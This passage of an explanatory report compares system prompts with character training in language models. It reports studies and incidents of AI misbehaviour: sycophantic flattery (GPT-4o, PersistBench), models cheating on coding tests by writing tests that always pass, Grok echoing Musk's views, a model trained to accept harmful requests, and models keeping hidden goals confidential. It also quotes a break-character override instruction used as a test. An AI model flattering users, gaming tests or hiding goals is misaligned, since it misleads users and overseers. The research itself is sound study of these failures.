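| Llama-4-Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 39.4% |

Robustness is the share of fully successful turns in each conversation, averaged over all 150 conversations. It understates how reliable the models are because every conversation must end with three failures. A conversation of N turns can score at most (N − 3)/N, which is about 84% at GPT-5's average length and 63% at Llama-4-Maverick's. Jia and colleagues report that many conversations end around turns 4 and 5 and again around turns 11 and 12, and they interpret both clusters as points where the models lose track of accumulated instructions. The early cluster is partly a product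 of the design, since no conversation can end before the third turn and the weakest attempts all stop soon after it. The later cluster is better evidence that length itself causes trouble.

Exact counts were again the hardest. GPT-5 used a keyword the required number of times in 91% of cases, but four of the ten models did so in less than 12%.

The constraints in EvolIF come from the user, not the developer, but the models also had a system prompt explaining the task's general requirements. Jia and colleagues removed it for 50 conversations with each of three models. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's robustness fell from 61.5% to 52.2%, and its conversations were nearly five turns shorter. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 3 points, and Llama-4-Maverick gained about 2. With only 50 conversations per model, these two smaller changes could easily be due to chance. Gemini's loss is large enough to suggest that a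 few general instructions at the start can help a strong model many turns later.

Stronger models than these have been released in 2026, and they can probably handle more rules or turns before they start to fail. The tests are better evidence of what makes rules hard to follow than of current limits.

### When the system prompt contains facts about the user

Many assistants now store facts from earlier conversations and add them to the system prompt of later ones. This lets the model remember that a user is vegetarian, but it also puts standing text before unrelated requests. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 combinations of memories and requests. In one, the user asked for deep-sea documentaries, and the memories included a fear of deep water after a diving accident. Models warned the user about the phobia.

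Two hundred cases test for such leaks between subjects, and another two hundred test for sycophancy, in which a stored belief or trait makes the model agree with the user when it should give an objective answer. The median failure rates were 53% for leaks and 98% for sycophancy. These rates don't estimate everyday behaviour, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three responses was bad. The other hundred cases required the model to use a memory, so that a model could not do well on the whole test by ignoring every memory.

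The main experiments used a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's. For five models and 50 cases of each type, Pulipaka and colleagues also tried general prompts modelled on Gemini's and Claude's. These are the sycophancy failures:

| Model | ChatGPT-style prompt | Gemini-style prompt | Claude-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 82% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
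| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Leaking failures rose for some models and fell for others, and no system prompt was consistently better. So changing the general system prompt didn't fix the problem, while changing the model made a big difference. The result is limited because three of the models were at or near 100%, where a small improvement wouldn't show, and because the researchers had removed instructions unrelated to the test from the prompts.

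GEPA, the prompt optimiser, produced a page of instructions for using memories, which tell the model to sort them by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as established fact. Averaged over five models, these instructions gave a better balance between avoiding misuse and using helpful memories than a prompt that told the model to ignore memories by default. But the gains came largely from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama-4-Maverick remained highly sycophantic with the same instructions. The effect of a rule also varied by model in Mu and colleagues' tests.

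Removing text from the prompt was more effective than adding rules about it, but had a worse side effect. When the researchers admitted only memories that closely resembled the request, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14% and leaks disappeared. However, the models then failed in 97% of cases where they needed a memory, up from 20%, because the filter had also removed useful memories.

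### Where researchers disagree

Studies of system prompts reach conflicting results on almost every question that Neumann and colleagues examined. Some papers report that stating values in the prompt makes unsafe output less frequent, and that an explicit order of priority settles conflicts between instructions. Others find that models sometimes follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher-priority one, or that reordering the rules changes the model's behaviour. Several report that models hold more firmly to values they already have, such as helpfulness, than to user-defined ones. Some papers recommend longer, more specific prompts, while others recommend shorter ones.

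There is more agreement about what makes rules fail. Long contexts, conflicting instructions and unfamiliar subjects come up repeatedly in the review, and the experiments above support the first two. The contradictions may also be smaller than they look, because Neumann and colleagues collected papers' claims without pooling their measurements or tracing how the claims changed over time. Papers on a 2023 model and a 2025 model can reach opposite conclusions and both be right, particularly if developers trained the newer model to follow its system prompt.

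Neumann and colleagues' main concern is that people mistake readable rules for reliable ones, and they don't expect better models to remove it. A user's conversation may fall under several sets of instructions, from the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and others in between, and each party may not see the others' instructions. Governments have nonetheless started to treat system prompts as evidence. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies may disclose a system prompt to help show that a model is politically neutral. The guidance that followed in December doesn't specify how to test whether the prompt has that effect. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, requires developers to give the system prompt to the people who evaluate the most advanced models. But it doesn't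 require a record of later changes, so a quick edit to the prompt can make an evaluation out of date.

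## Character and values: written in the prompt or trained in

A list of rules covers the situations a developer has foreseen, whereas a character should show in every situation. If the landlord wants his repair assistant to be patient and candid, the tenant should notice these traits when she reports a leak, complains about the rent or is deliberately rude. The landlord can describe the character in a system prompt, or a developer can train the model to have it without a prompt. AI companies call this kind of training character training.

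In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first open implementation of character training. They gave each of three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving assistants and a deliberately malicious one. They compared training against system prompts and activation steering. Steering leaves the weights unchanged but adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes, to push the output towards a trait.

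### How a constitution becomes training data

Each character starts as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid to tease the user gently, as long as it remains respectful.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The small model answers the same requests without the constitution. Some requests come from LIMA, and the researchers added others designed to bring out particular statements in the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then treats the larger model's answer as preferred and the small model's as rejected. This resembles Anthropic's 2021 context distillation, but it also trains the small model away from its own answers without the character.

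In the next stage, called introspection, the trained model writes more training data about itself. It answers each of ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, a thousand times. It also writes both sides of 2,000 ten-turn conversations. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts should teach it details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

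Earlier studies had found that models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues measured character through choices. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen, and a judge model guessed the trait from the answer. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, so the models ended up with much the same preferences. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions describe only what the assistant should be like.

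### Attempts to break character

The researchers tested how well the models stayed in character by adding instructions to 500 requests, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier then identified the character from each answer. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models stayed in character best on average.

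However, the added instruction means something different for a prompted model than for a trained one. A prompted model that drops its character when asked to stop role-playing is arguably behaving correctly, whereas a trained model has the character by default, so a request for its natural manner should bring the character out. The test therefore shows that training changed the default, but it is weaker evidence about how well a system prompt would maintain a character with users who never ask the model to drop it. Persistence can also annoy users who no longer want the jokes.

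Another test began each conversation with an answer from the original, untrained model, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". The trained model may copy the manner of the earlier answer. The classifier's score (maximum 1) was 0.79 for Llama after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both stages. For Qwen, it rose from 0.66 to 0.86. Introspection, the second stage, evidently made the character less dependent on the conversation so far. The researchers didn't run this test with system prompts.

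### Coherence and ability

Maiya and colleagues also had a judge model pick the more coherent of two answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that the fully trained model won.

| Fully trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| First stage of training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

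Steering sometimes made the answer unreadable. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a long run of hyphenated words in capitals. The version trained to be sarcastic replied with readable sarcasm about the user's research on YouTube.

The advantage over system prompts is less certain. For Gemma it is about one standard error, which chance could easily explain, and the researchers had the impression that Gemma exaggerated its prompted characters less than the other two models did. Larger models may also exaggerate less, but the experiment did not test this, since all three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also produced the answers used as training targets, so it may have favoured answers like its own. The researchers acknowledge that using a model as the judge risks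 circularity.

They conclude that training had little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious character, whose constitution asks for misleading advice. Llama's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 with that character. But "little or no effect" is too strong for the other characters. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 with both of the benevolent characters tested, and its score on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 59.5 to about 70. Still, the training doesn't seem to have made the model generally worse. They didn't run the same tests with system prompts or steering, and none of the tests measured how well a model follows detailed instructions.

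### What a persona prompt costs

Many people write persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a doctor or a senior engineer, because they hope for a more expert answer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) found that these prompts made models considerably worse at following instructions. The researchers collected real conversations in which users assigned a role and then a task. They wrote each request with and without the role, added the same IFEval-style constraints to both versions, and had a simulated user continue the conversation for three to five turns.

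The table shows how the role changed each model's scores, in percentage points of the scale. A program checked the constraints, and a judge model rated the other qualities against a checklist that didn't mention the role.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
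| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

In one example, the user asked for a brief hospital guideline on acute heart failure, with no commas and with the title in double angle brackets. Without a role, the model followed these constraints but wrote a generic guideline. When told to act as a cardiologist, it gave more expert detail but broke the constraints and invented a reference. A role probably leads the model to follow the conventions of a profession's documents, which can conflict with the user's other instructions. A tenant who tells the model to act as a property lawyer may get a sharper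 reading of her landlord's letter, but if she also asks for two sentences, the model will probably write more.

The loss of obedience is the best-supported of these results, because it appears in every model and its measurement doesn't depend on a judge. Ji and colleagues also stress invented detail, but the average change was at most 2.5 points, and two models improved slightly. The gains in depth remained after correcting for length. They were largest in the Qwen models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none, so a role brought that model mostly drawbacks. The comparison is cleanest on the first turn, because after that the simulated user was responding to two different conversations.

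These roles came from users, and a developer's system prompt may have a different effect. The experiments on character training didn't include constraints of this kind, so a trained character might have a similar drawback.

### The same persona in another model

A developer who has found a persona that works may want to keep it when a new model comes out. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (not the LIMA team), studied this in September 2026 with prompts that describe kinds of people, such as someone comfortable with risk. The model chooses between options A and B, and the effect of a persona attribute is the change in

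z = log p(A) − log p(B)

when that one attribute changes.

They measured each effect in a base model (x) and in its trained version (y), and looked for a multiplier g such that y ≈ g·x. Suppose a model with a cautious persona is equally likely to pick a safe or a risky option, and a bold persona raises z for the risky option by 0.5 in the base model. The base model then picks the risky option 62% of the time. If g = 2, the bold persona should raise z by 1.0 in the trained model, which would then pick the risky option 73% of the time.

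Training changes some effects more than others. In OLMo-3, most effects grew, but the effect of gender shrank in all three types of question tested. Separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question predicted that model's answers to new questions better than one shared multiplier did. The same was true to a lesser degree for Qwen2.5, and the evidence was weaker for the other five pairs of models.

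These patterns in persona effects were of little use outside the pair of models that produced them. When the researchers rescaled one pair's multipliers to fit another, the predictions were worse than with a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 combinations. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant gain. Even with the same models, the effects were worth measuring again after the prompt was reworded.

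The experiment used forced choices and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence of how well a patient or candid assistant would keep those traits after a change of model. Developers still have reason to retest a persona whenever they change models. GEPA's task instructions transferred between models more easily, perhaps because a persona's effect depends more on what each model associates with that kind of person.

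### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. Several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

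By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. The earlier prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the edited one instructed the model to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

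An OpenAI employee and Willison at first blamed the old system prompt. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The mistake was natural because people outside the company could read the leaked prompt but couldn't inspect the reward signals.

The prompt edit reached everyone almost at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI intended the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly but gives no figures for how well it worked. OpenAI evidently didn't want to rely on the edit alone, and the rollback followed within a day, so the episode can't show whether the edit would have been enough.

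### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made statements on X about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made early on 14 May. According to the company's statement, printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had explained an incident in February in the same way. After the May incident, the company began to publish Grok's system prompts.

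Publication didn't prevent the next failure. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added a public instruction over the weekend of 4 July not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that the update responsible took effect on 7 July and that xAI later removed the old code.

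If xAI's account is right, a few lines in the prompt undid within hours any restraint the model had learned in training. Anyone who could edit the prompt could therefore change the chatbot's behavior for all its users. But xAI had an interest in blaming the prompt rather than the model, and Czopek reports that Grok's training and source material probably also played a part. Grok might have responded less violently to the same lines if it had been trained differently.

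xAI also used prompts to treat faults that didn't start there. Willison (2025) quotes its statement on Grok 4, the model released that July. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what Musk or xAI had said, so as to agree with them. xAI changed the prompts to discourage this.

A small experiment from October 2026 separates the prompt's influence from the model's. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-4B, which refuses harmful requests, and trained a second version to accept them. They then gave each version system prompts that told it to do the opposite.

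| Model | No system prompt | Prompt to refuse harmful requests | Prompt to accept them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 0% accepted | 0% | 76.1% |
| Version trained to accept | 100% accepted | 26.2% | 100% |

Each prompt reversed most of the model's behaviour, which fits xAI's claim that a bad instruction can do great damage. But about a quarter of the trained behaviour remained in each direction. Even with a safety prompt, a badly trained model still complied with one harmful request in four.

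### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave to each method

OpenAI uses training to set ChatGPT's default behaviour. Its post on sycophancy describes fine-tuning on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards answers for, among other things, being correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. OpenAI uses system prompts for urgent corrections and for alternative personalities that users can select, and users can add their own instructions. After rolling back an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI planned to work on both training and system prompts to reduce the problem.

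Anthropic also trains character into its models. According to Maiya and colleagues, this training builds on the company's Constitutional AI method, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles, and aims for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. They add that AI companies have not disclosed the full details of their methods. Willison noted in 2025 that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, published its system prompts. Outsiders can therefore read the models' standing instructions, but traits instilled through training may not appear in them.

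OpenAI trains its models to perform selectable personalities well, so these personalities don't depend on the prompt alone. In one case, this training changed how the model behaved even without the personality prompt.

### A habit that escaped its prompt

After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company looked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The source was a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt describes a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

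The Nerdy prompt doesn't mention goblins. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. It applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as goblins became more common in answers given with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it. OpenAI thinks the habit also spread because answers written during training were reused as examples for later fine-tuning.

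OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI used a prompt to correct the behavior in its coding assistant, Codex. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that this prompt includes, twice, an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The model starts mentioning goblins again if someone deletes the instruction.

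### Why some habits spread further than others

Zhao and colleagues investigated when a habit trained with one prompt spreads to others. They took 15 system prompts and, with each of them in place, trained models on one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, flattering the user, reasoning briefly and cheating on coding tests. With two starting models, this made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrowly each habit stayed with its prompt by

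Δ = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts),

where B is how often the model shows the behaviour. In a later run, they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so 56.0% of the time with that prompt and 39.4% with others, so Δ was 16.6 points and the habit had spread widely.

Their explanation is that a model's default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, influences its behaviour even when a prompt calls for another persona. Training with a prompt that keeps the model close to this default changes the default itself, so the habit appears everywhere, while training with a prompt that takes the model far from it mostly changes the behaviour linked to that prompt.

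To test this, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts, once with each prompt and once with no prompt. The further a prompt moved this average from the no-prompt average, the more the habit was limited to that prompt. The mean correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The average may also reflect features of a prompt that have little to do with persona, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the explanation.

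A training experiment gives stronger support. The researchers first used ordinary web text to train a model with a "Playful Mentor" prompt to answer as it would without one. When they then taught it to cheat with that prompt in place, Δ was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the cheating spread completely. For goblins, the same treatment lowered Δ only from 61.9 to 51.3. Closeness to the default evidently matters, but much more for some behaviours than for others.

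The explanation also suggests a way to contain a habit. For a training prompt c, a request x and a response y, the researchers minimised

−log p_θ(y | c, x) + D_KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)),

where p₀ is the model before training. The first term teaches the behaviour with the prompt, and the second penalises any change in the model's answers without it. Context distillation does the opposite, since it makes the unprompted model behave like the prompted one. With the penalty, the Qwen model mentioned goblins 61.0% of the time with its training prompt but only 4.5% of the time with others.

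A related penalty worked in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the model could cheat by writing its own test that always passed. Without the penalty, the cheating rate reached 49.8% with the training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it stayed at or below 0.2% with every prompt tested. Accuracy with the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2% with the penalty and to 45.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning. These results varied by several points between runs, so the evidence that the penalty stops cheating is much clearer than the evidence that it preserves the accuracy gain.

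### Prompts that absorb part of the training

A prompt can also limit what a model learns by asking for the behaviour being trained. When a model trains on a correct token with probability p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a prompt raises the probability from 10% to 90%, the signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The weights then change less, and the behaviour may be weaker when the prompt is removed. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers use this effect to keep out bad habits by requesting them during training. It worked only partly in the programming experiment, where cheating still occurred in 23% to 45% of responses, depending on the prompt.

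Fine-tuning a model to admit factual errors can also make it more likely to disclose hidden goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been correct. They then gave the model secret goals in longer tasks, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep them confidential. When questioned, the original model never revealed any details, while the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

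Li and colleagues repeated the training with different system prompts. A narrow prompt, which told the model to admit factual errors, removed the effect in two of the four tasks. With that prompt present, the examples showed a model following an instruction, so training on them did less to make the model more honest in general. A broad prompt, which gave the model a persona of uncompromising honesty, led it to reveal more details in two of the four tasks.

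The inoculation account suggests that the persona should also weaken the lesson, since it too prompts the model to be honest. The results may differ because a general description of character raises the probability of each training answer less than an exact instruction does, which leaves more for the model to learn in its weights. The Persona Hierarchy Model could also explain the difference if an honest persona is close to the assistant's default, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how close it is. Under the inoculation account, a third prompt, which forbade admissions, should have strengthened the lesson most because the model had to learn against its instructions, but it increased disclosure in only one task. Results from one model and four tasks don't yield a general rule for writing such prompts, and Li and colleagues expect that developers will have to tune them case by case.
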